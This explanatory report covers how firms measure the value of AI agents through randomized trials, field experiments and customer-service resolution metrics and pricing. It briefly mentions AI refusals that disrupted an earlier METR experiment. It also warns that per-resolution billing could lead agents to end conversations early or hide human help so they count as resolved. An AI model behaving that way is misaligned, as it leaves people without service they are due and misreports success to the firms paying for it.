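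Chance can skew the results of a small trial. In METR's first trial, the tasks on which developers could use AI took 34% longer on average, but they also happened to be slightly harder. Before randomly assigning the tasks, Becker and colleagues had collected the developers' forecasts of how long each would take. They used these forecasts to correct for the difference in difficulty, which reduced the figure to 19%.

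A firm that intends to give everyone the agent can still randomise the order in which they get it. In this staggered rollout, the people who are waiting serve as the comparison group. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a trial in which 66 practitioners received an AI scribe in three random waves of 22. The trial took 24 weeks, according to Consultant360. The analysis has to compare people in the same weeks, because later weeks have more users and may differ in other ways, such as the number of patients with flu.

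### Offered the agent, or used it?

Many people who receive an agent hardly use it. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone who was offered the agent, whether or not they used it. If an agent cuts costs by 10% in the 30% of cases where staff use it, and changes nothing elsewhere, the total cost falls by 3%, assuming the cases cost about the same to begin with.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this dilution. The researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX or no scribe. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the control group, even though physicians used it in only 29.5% of visits. If Nabla made no difference to the other visits, it saved roughly a third of the time in the visits where they used it. With DAX, time fell by 1.7%, which could easily be chance.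 The confidence intervals for the two products overlap widely, so the trial doesn't establish that Nabla is better.

The figure a firm needs depends on what it is buying. Suppose it handles 1,000 cases a month at $40 each, and the agent saves 10%, or $4, in each of the 300 cases where staff use it. The total saving is $1,200. If the vendor charges a flat $2,000 a month, the firm loses $800, but a manager who applied the 10% to every case would expect to save $4,000 and gain $2,000 after the fee. A firm deciding whether to buy the agent for everyone should therefore use the intention-to-treat effect. If the vendor charges per use, the firm should compare the price of each use with the $4 saving.

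Neither figure shows what would happen if managers pushed staff to use the agent more. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that, in a study of more than 1,800 scribe users, those who used the scribe for over half their visits saved three times as much documentation time. But only 32% used it that often, perhaps because it suited their work, and reluctant colleagues might gain much less. A firm can find out by randomly choosing who gets extra training or reminders.

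Comparing keen users with the control group and leaving out everyone else would undo the lottery, because the keen users selected themselves.

### How many cases does a trial need?

A common rule of thumb gives the number of cases needed in each group:

n = 16σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual cases vary, and δ is the smallest difference the firm wants to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

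Suppose profit per case has a standard deviation of $20 and the firm wants to detect a gain of $0.50. It needs 16 × 400 ÷ 0.25 = 25,600 cases in each group. A gain of $5 would take only 256, because a difference ten times as large needs a hundredth of the cases. If staff use the agent in only 30% of cases, a gain of $0.50 in those cases averages $0.15 across all cases, and each group needs about 284,000 cases.

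Time savings are far easier to detect than the profit they produce. If an agent saves two minutes per case and the time per case has a standard deviation of ten minutes, a trial needs 16 × 100 ÷ 4 = 400 cases per group to detect the saving. At $30 an hour, two minutes are worth $1, so a firm that turns half of the saved time into profit gains $0.50 per case. Profit also varies with prices, order size and whether the customer pays. If its standard deviation is $20 per case, detecting the gain takes 16 × 400 ÷ 0.25 = 25,600 cases per group, 64 times as many.

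Rare losses add still more noise. If one case in a hundred ends in a $5,000 error, the loss per case from those errors alone has a standard deviation of about $500. Raising σ from $20 to $500 multiplies the required sample by 625. It is usually more practical to measure time and error rates in the trial, then convert both into money using separate estimates of the realisation rate and the cost of an error. The converted result will be less certain than the trial's measurements, but a small trial that measured profit directly would probably have been too noisy to detect any effect.

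The rule also assumes that cases are independent, which they aren't if the firm randomises workers and each worker handles many cases. In the emergency-department study, differences between physicians accounted for 39% of the remaining variation in documentation time. If each worker's cases are that similar and each handles 20, the required number of cases rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.39, or about 8.4, from 25,600 to 215,000. Randomising individual cases avoids most of this increase, and so does comparing each worker with their own earlier record, because a naturally slow worker was also slow before the trial.

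### Spillovers, shifting outcomes and changing agents

Even a large random sample gives a biased result if the groups affect each other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an employee with an AI tool who shares its templates with colleagues in the control group. The colleagues improve, so the tool looks less useful than it is. People who know they are in the control group may also become discouraged, which makes the tool's effect look larger, or work harder to prove themselves, which makes it look smaller.

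Spillovers can also create an apparent gain. If salespeople with an agent win ten customers from colleagues without one, the groups will differ by twenty customers even though the firm has gained none. Randomising whole offices or regions reduces the problem when they serve separate customers, but it leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

The firm should also choose its main outcome before the trial starts. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. A manager who counted lines would have reported a large gain from tools that made the work slower. METR avoided this by defining each task before randomly deciding whether AI was allowed, then measuring how long the task took. Choosing the outcome afterwards also makes it easy to pick one that improved by chance. If a firm tests twenty unrelated outcomes and the agent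 affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises thinking about evaluation as early as possible in a project's design. This is partly because a firm that has already given the agent to everyone can no longer randomly choose who gets it, and may not have recorded how long the work took before.

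Agents can change during a trial too, sometimes because the provider updates the model without telling anyone. The average result across two versions may not be accurate for either. A firm can ask the vendor to freeze the version, but it might then spend six months testing a version it no longer wants to use. Or it can record the version used for each case and keep randomising, so that every version has a comparison group from the same weeks.

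Trials can also compare an old model with a new one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, which avoided the refusals that affected METR's earlier experiment. A firm can use this design to judge whether an upgrade is worth its price, but not whether it would be better off without AI.

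### Is a trial worth the trouble?

A trial's extra costs to a firm are mainly planning, record-keeping and analysis, plus whatever the firm loses by withholding a good agent from the control group. If the agent earns $0.50 per case, withholding it from 25,600 cases costs $12,800, and the firm saves that amount if the agent instead loses $0.50 per case. Managers often object that trials cost too much, but a firm would pay its own staff for the work done during the trial anyway. In METR's first trial, that work took about 490 hours of developers' time, or roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour.

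For a firm with a million cases a year, the right decision is worth $500,000 a year, so the trial is cheap by comparison. A firm with 10,000 cases a year could gain at most $5,000 a year and would need five years to collect enough cases for the trial. It should settle for a comparison team and some timed work, or just try the agent if it costs little and is easy to remove.

Delay is a more serious objection, since a better model may come out before the trial ends. A firm with enough volume can avoid the wait by launching the agent at once and withholding it from a random 5% of cases. Because the groups are so unequal, detecting the $0.50 gain would take about 270,000 cases, including 13,500 withheld ones, but most customers and staff would have the agent from the first day.

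Choosing by lottery who gets the agent first is at least as fair as giving it to a team the manager favours, though some employees will still think it unfair that colleagues get a useful tool before them. While nobody knows whether the agent helps, the control group may be better off without it. UW Health introduced its agent in waves, so nobody had to go without it permanently. The fairness objection is stronger where staff already rely on an agent and a trial would take it away. In that case, the firm can let everyone keep the current version and randomise who gets the next one first.

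## What have field experiments with deployed agents found?

Companies have tested agents in randomized experiments with real shoppers, patients and job applicants. Most of these agents saved time or raised sales, though some made no measurable difference. None of the researchers subtracted an agent's full cost from the gains it produced, so the experiments are good evidence about work and sales but only indirect evidence about profit.

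### Answering customers under supervision

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly gave an agent to 302 of 647 customer-service workers for 17 days. The agent chatted with customers on its own, but only about standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of the study's roughly 681,000 chats. The workers supervised those chats and handled the rest themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their chats without an agent.

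The researchers compared how each group's results changed from the two weeks before. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals based on their standard errors. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days.

| | All chats | Chats open to the agent | Other chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −3.2% (−4.5 to −1.8) | −15.5% (−20.6 to −10.0) | −1.8% (−3.1 to −0.4) |
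| Repeat contacts, percentage points | +0.3 (−0.5 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.6 to +5.2) | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.12) | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) | +0.09 (+0.03 to +0.16) |

The agent answered customers faster, but they liked its answers less. It is uncertain whether it solved their problems as often. Repeat contacts rose, but the increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis, which used daily data. It was significant when the researchers analysed the data by hour.

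The agent also improved chats it took no part in. Workers had fewer routine questions to answer, so they switched away from their other customers less often, and those customers got faster service and gave higher ratings. These chats were so numerous that they accounted for roughly two-thirds of the total time saved, which a manager measuring only the agent's own chats would have missed.

Converting the time saved into money takes several assumptions. The average chat lasted 462 seconds, so a 3.2% cut saves about 15 seconds. Workers had about three chats open at once, so the labour saved is perhaps five seconds per chat. At an assumed $10 an hour, that is worth 1.4 cents per chat across all chats. Because the agent could be used in only a few of them, the saving is about 24 cents for each chat where it could be used, and the agent could pay for itself if it cost less than that per chat to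 run.

But Alibaba did not collect those 24 cents during the experiment, because it paid its workers by the chat, including for standardised chats that the agent handled. To profit, it would have to lower the rate or get the same number of chats answered in fewer paid hours. Wang and colleagues did not measure the agent's running cost or whether dissatisfied customers later bought less. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, so the decision probably did not depend on the results.

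### When a person takes over

A monitoring program alerted the worker when the agent couldn't handle a question or the customer seemed frustrated, and workers could also step in without an alert. The agent began 11,069 chats, which Wang and colleagues sorted by how they went. They then matched each one to a similar chat handled by a worker who didn't have the agent.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts, points | Rating |
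|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | −0.6 | −0.86 |
| Program flagged a question beyond the agent | 44% | +21% | +0.4 | −0.01 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3.2 | −0.52 |
| Program flagged frustration | 9% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |

A takeover adds time because the customer goes through the agent's failed attempt and then a conversation with a human. The extra time preserved service quality when the question was too hard for the agent, but not when the customer was frustrated. Workers who took over chats with frustrated customers wrote fewer messages (8.9 on average, against 10.0 for the hard questions) and did less to find information or offer solutions. The researchers suspect that workers put in less effort when a chat seems beyond saving, and they recommend stepping in earlier.

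That advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than that from the lottery. The program selected these customers because they were frustrated, and some would have been just as annoyed with a person, so their low ratings are partly due to how they were selected. Alibaba could settle the question by randomly varying how early the program raises the alarm.

The first row shows a problem with judging an agent by containment, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human. Customers in these chats came back no more often than usual, so the agent apparently solved their problems, but they rated it almost a full point lower.

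An earlier, better-known experiment in customer support tested an AI assistant for human workers, which is a different kind of tool. As Lobentanzer recounts, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support workers who received the assistant. Productivity rose by 15% on average, with most of the gain going to less experienced workers. The quality of the most experienced workers' output sometimes fell. Because people still handled the conversations, the 15% is a poor forecast for an agent that deals with customers itself.

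### Selling more with the same staff

Sales are a closer measure of profit than time saved. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses seven experiments that a large international shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The platform randomly assigned consumers in six of them and products in the seventh. Two of the seven applications, a chatbot and a chargeback tool, were agents, and the other five wrote, rewrote or translated text.

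| Application | Compared with | Size and length | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Automatic reply that no help is available | 44,614 consumers, two months | Sales +16.3% (+5 to +28) |
| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation | 1.8 million consumers, nine days | Sales +2.9% (+0.1 to +5.7) |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, or none | 4.8 million consumers, one week | Sales +2.1% (+0.4 to +3.7) |
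| Marketing messages to phones | Standard human-written messages | 13.7 million consumers, one day | Sales +1.6% (−5 to +8) |
| Titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products, 12 days | Sales −4.5% (−12 to +3) |
| Contesting chargebacks (reversed card payments) | Outsourced workers | About 30,000 consumers, two months | Success rate +15% |
| Live chat translation | Staff writing in English | About 200,000 consumers, one month | Satisfaction +5.2% |

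The first three applications raised sales. The results for marketing messages and adverts are compatible with no effect. The last two figures come from the platform's own analysts and have no measure of uncertainty.

The chatbot's 16.3% increase in sales is so large partly because shoppers without it got no answer at all, as the platform reserved its human staff for problems after a purchase. In a further experiment, the chatbot sold 3.7% more than human staff did, but the interval runs from about −6% to +14%, so either could sell more. A chatbot that passed difficult questions to a person sold 11.5% more than people alone, which is suggestive but could still be chance. A shop that already answers these questions should therefore expect labour savings rather than a 16% increase in sales.

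Product descriptions followed the same pattern: among products with English text, AI descriptions raised sales by 6.5% where the existing description had fewer than 50 words, and had no significant effect where it was longer. The advert titles may have failed because nobody had adapted the model to advertising. The model dropped eye-catching phrases such as "New Arrival", and the adverts got fewer views and clicks.

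Fang and colleagues count the added sales as a productivity gain, though no worker became faster. Productivity is output divided by inputs, and a shop's output is its sales. Prices, staff and equipment were the same in both groups, so if one group buys $103 of goods and the other $100, the first group's version of the shop is 3% more productive. Economists call this total factor productivity because it compares output with labour and capital together.

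The calculation leaves out the cost of buying and delivering the extra goods and the cost of building and running the AI. The chatbot added about $0.27 in sales per consumer who asked a question. If the platform keeps 20% of a sale after paying for the goods and delivery, it gains 5.5 cents per consumer, and the chatbot loses money if it costs more than that. The researchers did not have the platform's AI costs and say they cannot estimate a return on investment.

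The sales seem genuine. More people bought something, while the average basket stayed about the same size. Returns fell by 3.9% with the new product descriptions and 11.4% with the marketing messages.

Fang and colleagues also estimate that four of the applications together add $4.63 to $5.18 in sales per consumer per year. This is probably too high for a typical consumer. More than half of the estimate comes from the search tool, which the platform tested for nine days on shoppers using Arabic, Japanese and Polish, languages that its old translation had handled poorly. Another $1.31 to $1.64 is based on the assumption that a typical consumer asks a pre-purchase question once every two months.

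### A vendor's test of its own sales agent

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a much newer and larger experiment. Between May and September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, a sales agent called Javo, or an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the same tools and appearance as Javo. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the usual human chat instead. Across the 85 sites that take orders or bookings, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%).

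Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, founded the company that sells Javo. The paper presents the 10.0% as a final result, which it cannot be. It defines revenue as net of refunds and cancellations up to 30 October, but the paper was already circulating on 20 October. Ten more days of refunds would probably change little, since customers cancelled about as often with Javo as without it.

The results are also hard to reconcile. Revenue per visitor with Javo was 16.9% higher than with the GPT-5.2 agent but only 10.0% higher than with no agent, which implies that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue by about 6% compared with no agent. The two agents could affect visitors differently only after a visitor wrote a message, which 8% of visitors did. Javo turned 21.6% more of them into customers than the GPT-5.2 agent did. For that to raise total revenue by 16.9%, this 8% of visitors would have to supply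 78% of the revenue, unless Javo also made them spend much more per order.

Tannenbaum does not claim that the study was registered or had an independent statistical review. The 10.0% is a vendor's provisional figure and should not be used in a business case until someone else has checked the data.

If the data hold up, the study's best feature is that it tested the same agent on benchmarks and with real shoppers. On the retail part of τ-bench, which tests whether an agent follows a store's policies while using its software, Javo and the best general-purpose model tied at 73%. A buyer who relied on that benchmark would have seen no reason to prefer Javo. On SalesLLM, a benchmark with simulated customers, Javo scored 7.01 out of 10 and the general-purpose model 6.21, which matches their order with live shoppers.

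SalesLLM predicted less well how Javo compares with people. Human sellers with one to three years' experience scored 6.13, well below Javo. On the live sites, 11.26% of the people who chatted with Javo became customers, against 11.20% of those who chatted with staff, half of whom had been in their jobs for at least 25 months. The interval for the relative difference runs from −5% to +6%.

Choosing the highest scorer on SalesLLM could have been harmful. A version of Javo trained without examples of the store's limits, such as which discounts it may offer, scored 7.13 on SalesLLM, higher than the version that went live, but its score on τ-bench fell to 58%.

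Tannenbaum puts the cost of a conversation at $0.06 for Javo and $3.40 for human staff. The $0.06 covers computing and monitoring. A shop would instead pay the vendor's price plus the cost of connecting the agent to its catalogue, so its return depends on those figures.

### Sorting and preparing work for specialists

Some agents leave the decision to a person and are meant to make that person faster. In 2025, Microsoft tested two of its security agents that work this way. Both tests were randomized trials with experienced people, but the participants did exercises rather than live work, so the results show what the agents can do under good conditions.

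*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) gave 167 outside security analysts a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming they looked only at the emails it flagged. About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so perfect sorting alone would shrink the queue to about an eighth of its size. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

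The agent had sorted this small set of emails without a mistake. Bono also calculated the gain for an agent that misses a fifth of malicious emails, which is close to the rate Microsoft measured on larger samples, and for a queue in which 20% of the emails are malicious, and it fell to 3.1 times.

Analysts and the less accurate agent together caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts alone. The difference is not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a harmful drop. In a company with 119 malicious emails among 1,000 reports, a 9-point drop would mean about 11 more going unnoticed. One successful attack could cost more than the agent saves in analysts' time.

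Having people double-check the emails that the agent clears may not help much. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 54% of the analysts who saw its verdict caught the email, compared with 83% of those working without the agent. These percentages correspond to the share of errors that reviewers catch in the expected-cost formula. Bono concludes that analysts may as well skip the cleared emails. A more cautious firm could have them check a random sample without seeing the agent's verdict.

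The second trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), tested an agent that helps manage the rules for who may log in to a company's systems. The researchers hired 162 freelancers to work on a simulated organisation and randomly gave 79 of them the agent's suggestions. Those with the agent had an average total score of 2.66 out of 4 over four tasks, 48% higher than the 1.80 for those without it. They also took about 35% less time, or 43% less after adjusting for the time the others would have needed to reach the same accuracy.

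The biggest improvement was in finding security rules the organisation lacked, where the score tripled from 0.15 to 0.46 (1 is perfect). An administrator would still have to check work of that quality. Bono and colleagues warn that a real deployment may add integration costs and other friction, and they did not measure the value of a better login rule.

### Scribes and interviewers

Lukac and colleagues ran a trial of two AI scribes, Nabla and Microsoft's DAX, in clinics across 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 17.2%. DAX's 1.7% cut was not statistically significant, with an interval from a 9.4% cut to a 5.9% increase.

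Lobentanzer compares these results with Microsoft's advertised saving of five minutes per consultation with DAX. The two figures measure different things, since the five minutes may include work other than writing notes. But if a note takes five minutes to write, a 9.5% cut saves less than 30 seconds per note, or under ten minutes over a day of twenty patients.

About 15% of the physicians with a scribe never used it. Those who did were lukewarm about whether its notes were as good as their own, and they reported occasional clinically significant errors. Having to find and correct those errors may partly explain the disappointing time savings. The trial's main outcome, time spent on notes, doesn't measure the effects of errors that nobody noticed.

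An agent that interviews job applicants produced larger effects. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision. The jobs were entry-level customer-service posts in the Philippines, and the agent belonged to the participating recruitment firm, PSG Global Solutions, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The researchers' registry entry, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), lists a March 2025 start date.

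Applicants the agent interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it 30 days later. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. With so many applicants, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

The 17% increase in workers who stayed for 30 days is measured across all applicants, including those who were never hired. Since 18% more of the applicants interviewed by AI started work, the share of new workers who stayed that long was about the same in both groups. The figure therefore doesn't show that the agent finds more loyal workers, though Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants interviewed by AI were more likely to stay at their jobs.

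More hires are worth money if the firm has vacancies to fill. If the number of vacancies is fixed, the firm benefits by needing about 15% fewer applicants to fill them. The agent also saves some of the time recruiters spent interviewing. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review interviews by the agent and that technical faults disrupted about 7% of them. If a recruiter used to spend 20 minutes on an interview and five on reviewing it, the agent would cut the total from 25 minutes to ten. If the interview took only five minutes, the agent would save no time.

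### Writing code with little supervision

The best large study of agents that write software largely on their own is observational. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 proposed changes to software projects through review and 90 days of maintenance. The changes came from five commercial coding agents and comparable human programmers. The agents' code contained fewer patterns that suggest a security weakness, and none of the five agents caused more maintenance per line than people did. The agents differed more from one another than from people. Project teams undid changes by OpenAI's Codex half as often as human changes, and changes by a rival agent, Devin, 1.3 times as often as human changes.

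The result is reassuring for firms that worry agents will leave them with a lot of bad code, but people choose which tasks to give an agent. If they give it easier tasks, its changes will survive more often for that reason alone.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found less favourable results. Agents made projects much faster only where the developers had not used AI before, and in every setting the code became more complex and triggered more automatic warnings. Both studies can be right. If an agent writes 150 lines for a feature that a person would write in 100, the same maintenance per line means 50% more maintenance in total. Neither study measures the software's value, so a firm can use them to decide which risks to watch but not to estimate a return.

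### Who gains, and for how long

The effects tend to be largest where the alternative was weakest. The shopping chatbot answered customers who would otherwise have had no reply, the product descriptions helped most on nearly empty pages, and the login agent helped most with a task that people did badly. A firm should therefore try agents where customers get no answer or nobody has time to do the work, before trying them on work that competent people already do well.

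Inexperienced people often gain more too. On the shopping platform, the gains were larger among consumers who had bought little before. Novices gained most from the support assistant. In METR's first trial, AI slowed down developers who knew their projects unusually well. The evidence is weaker for small businesses. An early version of Fang and colleagues' paper reported larger gains for small and new sellers, but in the later version most of those differences are not statistically significant.

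Results from exercises may be too optimistic for ordinary work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of experiments on generative AI in general, found productivity gains of about 20–60% in controlled settings and 15–30% in the field. More than 70% of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks. Microsoft's 43% and 6.5-fold gains belong with the controlled results, so the same agents would probably produce smaller gains in a busy security department.

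The other limit is that the experiments were short. Alibaba's lasted 17 days and the shopping platform's lasted between a day and two months. Even Javo's five months are too short to show whether customers come back. Effects could fade as the novelty wears off, or grow as workers learn what to delegate. The agents are also out of date. The shopping chatbot is from 2023 and Alibaba's agent is from 2024, so today's models would probably need fewer takeovers. Better models would not by themselves change how Alibaba pays its workers or how carefully an analyst checks an email the agent has cleared.

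Measuring more outcomes would not always require a new experiment. Alibaba already knows which workers had the agent and which customers they served. It could add the agent's running costs, the number of work hours the company paid for, and what those customers spent over the following year. Together with the 3.2% saving in time, these figures could be used to estimate the agent's profit or loss.

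## How is value counted when agents answer customers?

Customer service is probably the most closely measured use of AI agents. A large company handles enough contacts for small changes to show within weeks. It knows roughly what a contact costs, and it can usually see within days whether the customer came back. Many of these records are older than the agents. According to Chargebee, a billing-software company, the customer-service software maker Intercom was tracking whether conversations ended in a resolution long before it built its agent, Fin. But two companies can each report that an agent resolves 70% of enquiries and mean quite different things by "resolves".

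### Containment and resolution

A contact is contained when it ends without reaching a human, whether or not the agent solved the problem. It is resolved when the agent solves the problem. Suppose 100 customers write to an agent and 30 of them reach a person. Of the other 70, 45 get what they needed, 15 give up and 10 phone the next day. Containment is 70%, but resolution is 45%.

Repeat attempts by the same customer push containment up further. If someone asks the agent about a missing parcel three times, gives up each time and then phones, three of the four contacts count as contained. The dashboard will show 75% containment even though the agent never solved the problem.

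Companies still rely on containment because the software records every handoff to a person, but they have to infer resolution from what customers say or do afterwards. Most customers say nothing, and BTW Media calls silence "a weak signal" because a customer who doesn't return may be satisfied or have gone to a competitor.

The choice of definition can change the reported figure substantially. Zendesk, another maker of customer-service software, distinguishes contained resolutions, where the agent handled a request and nobody followed up, from verified ones, where a further check suggests that the customer was satisfied. Its automated resolution rate counted only verified resolutions until 18 May 2026, when it began to count both, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). If a firm has 1,000 conversations, of which 400 end in verified resolutions and 200 in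 contained ones, its rate rises from 40% to 60% with no change in service. Zendesk warned customers about the increase, recalculated up to two years of past figures and still bills only for verified resolutions. But a manager who compares an old slide with the new dashboard could mistake the change in definition for a 20-point improvement.

### Half the contacts, but 28% of the work

Even a true resolution rate can mislead, because agents tend to take the easy contacts. Suppose 60 of every 100 contacts take five minutes and 40 take fifteen, and an agent fully resolves 50 of the five-minute ones.

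| | Contacts | Average minutes | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 100 | 9 | 900 |
| Taken by the agent | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Left for staff | 50 | 13 | 650 |

The agent has automated half the contacts but reduced the total time by only 28%. A business case based on 50 contacts at the old average of nine minutes each would have predicted a saving of 450 minutes, which is 80% too high.

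Staff handle each kind of contact exactly as fast as before, but their average contact now takes 13 minutes instead of nine, so they finish 4.6 an hour instead of 6.7. A manager who sets targets by the average could conclude that their productivity has fallen by almost a third. Satisfaction scores can shift in the same way. If staff are left with the disputes and the angry customers, their ratings will fall, and the agent will look better by comparison.

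A firm can avoid both mistakes by sorting contacts into types before it deploys the agent and then comparing time and ratings within each type. It should also not assume that 28% less work means 28% fewer staff. Call centres hire for their busiest hours, so if the agent mostly removes contacts at night, the firm may need nearly as many people as before.

### Paying for results

Companies used to buy customer-service software by the seat, paying a fee for each employee who used it. Several vendors now charge for each problem their agent resolves. Sierra, which sells such agents, argues in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that this aligns the interests of vendor and buyer, because the vendor earns nothing when its agent fails. It also points out that a vendor charging by the seat loses licence fees whenever its agent replaces staff.

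Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, has priced its agents in three ways. It began by charging $2 per conversation, whatever the result. In May 2025 it added a price of $0.10 per action, such as updating a customer's record (Salesforce, 2025). In July 2026 it began selling a ready-made Help Agent for $2 per resolution. If an agent resolves 70% of conversations, $2 per conversation works out at $2.86 per resolution, so the new price is 30% lower.

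The main vendors define a billable result differently. Fin and Zendesk publish their rules in detail. A Salesforce executive explained the company's rules to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. Sierra doesn't publish prices, and Pejchinoska describes the range below as reported but unconfirmed. The Zendesk price is also uncertain. eesel AI's *Understanding Zendesk AI pricing* gives $1.50 for volumes bought in advance and $2 otherwise, while Díaz's *Zendesk AI Review (2026)* describes an allowance in dollars rather than a bundle of resolutions.

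| Agent | Price in 2026 | What the vendor bills as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | The customer confirms that the answer helped, or doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours; also some planned handoffs to staff |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | At least two turns of messages, with no handoff and no negative final feedback, or with positive final feedback |
| Zendesk | Reportedly $1.50 to $2 | No follow-up for 72 hours, and a language model judges from the text that the customer was satisfied |
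| Sierra | Reportedly $1 to $2.50 | Whatever the contract defines, such as a solved problem or a cancellation prevented |

Salesforce now owns two of these products, having completed its purchase of Fin (formerly Intercom) on 10 September (Salesforce, 2026). It charges $0.99 per resolution for one and $2 per resolution for the other, though the products target different sizes of customer.

### Who decides that a case is resolved?

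In three of the four products, the vendor's own software determines whether the vendor gets paid. At launch, Salesforce promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Under the rules Martin reports, Salesforce waives the charge only if the customer says they are unhappy. If an unhappy customer exchanges a few messages with the Help Agent and closes the tab without saying so, the session expires after two hours and Salesforce bills $2. Phone sessions expire after ten minutes. The executive, Prasad Raje, told Martin that Salesforce cannot see why a customer closes a tab or what they do next.

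Fin's rules have the same weakness, which the company acknowledges. If a frustrated customer leaves without asking for more help, Fin counts an "assumed resolution" and charges $0.99. It removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, even in another billing period, but the rule doesn't address customers who phone instead.

Zendesk's approach is stricter because it waits longer and then checks the conversation. Zendesk (2026) describes the check as independent, but a model in Zendesk's own service performs it. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a similar arrangement, in which the company's language model judges whether its agent succeeded. A check based only on the text also can't confirm whether a promised refund arrived. A buyer can test such a model cheaply by having staff follow up a random sample of the cases it passed.

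One of Zendesk's customers did a check of this kind under earlier rules, which let Zendesk count an automatic email as a resolution if the recipient clicked on a suggested article and neither the recipient nor the support staff replied for 72 hours. If the support team was slow, Zendesk could therefore bill for a request that nobody had answered. In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, the Zendesk customer wrote that about 30 of 100 real tickets had not been resolved automatically. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 21% and 40%. People with a billing problem are also more likely to post about it, so other customers may have had far fewer errors. If 30% of billed cases were wrong, a price of $1.50 would mean paying $2.14 per real resolution.

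Paying per resolution moves some risk to the vendor. If the agent fails and hands the customer to a person, the vendor has spent money on computing and receives nothing. This gives the vendor a good reason to improve the agent, but also a reason to define resolution loosely, make human help hard to find, or have the agent end conversations early. *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* warns that a metric tied to money becomes a target, and advises buyers to get the definition in writing. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts haggling over definitions and "fuzzy math".

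The definition of a billable outcome can also widen after the contract begins. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (March 2026) announced that Fin would also charge for some conversations that it passes to a person. The reasoning is fair, since Fin can save employees time before the handoff. In a disputed transaction, for example, it might collect the details and update the records before an employee approves the result. At $30 an hour for staff, saving two minutes covers the $0.99 fee. But the charge depends on where the buyer wrote the handoff instruction. A handoff set up within one of Fin's procedures costs $0.99, while one that follows the buyer's general escalation rules is free. Zendesk doesn't charge for handoffs at all.

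A rising bill may therefore mean that the agent is solving more problems, or that the definition of a result has broadened.

The buyer also keeps the largest risk. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that they are insured abroad, the customer may thank it and leave. This would count as a success under every definition based on the conversation, and the vendor would collect its fee. The loss would come months later, and the contract price does not cover it.

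### Why a price per resolution is not the value of one

Salesforce's prices for agents are only loosely connected to the value the agents provide. In an example from *Agentforce Pricing*, an agent takes two actions to tell a customer where their order is, which costs $0.20. If a Help Agent resolved the same question, it would cost $2, though the customer would learn the same thing. At a resolution rate of 70%, paying per action is cheaper unless the agent takes more than 14 actions per conversation. However, the per-action price excludes data charges that the Help Agent's price includes.

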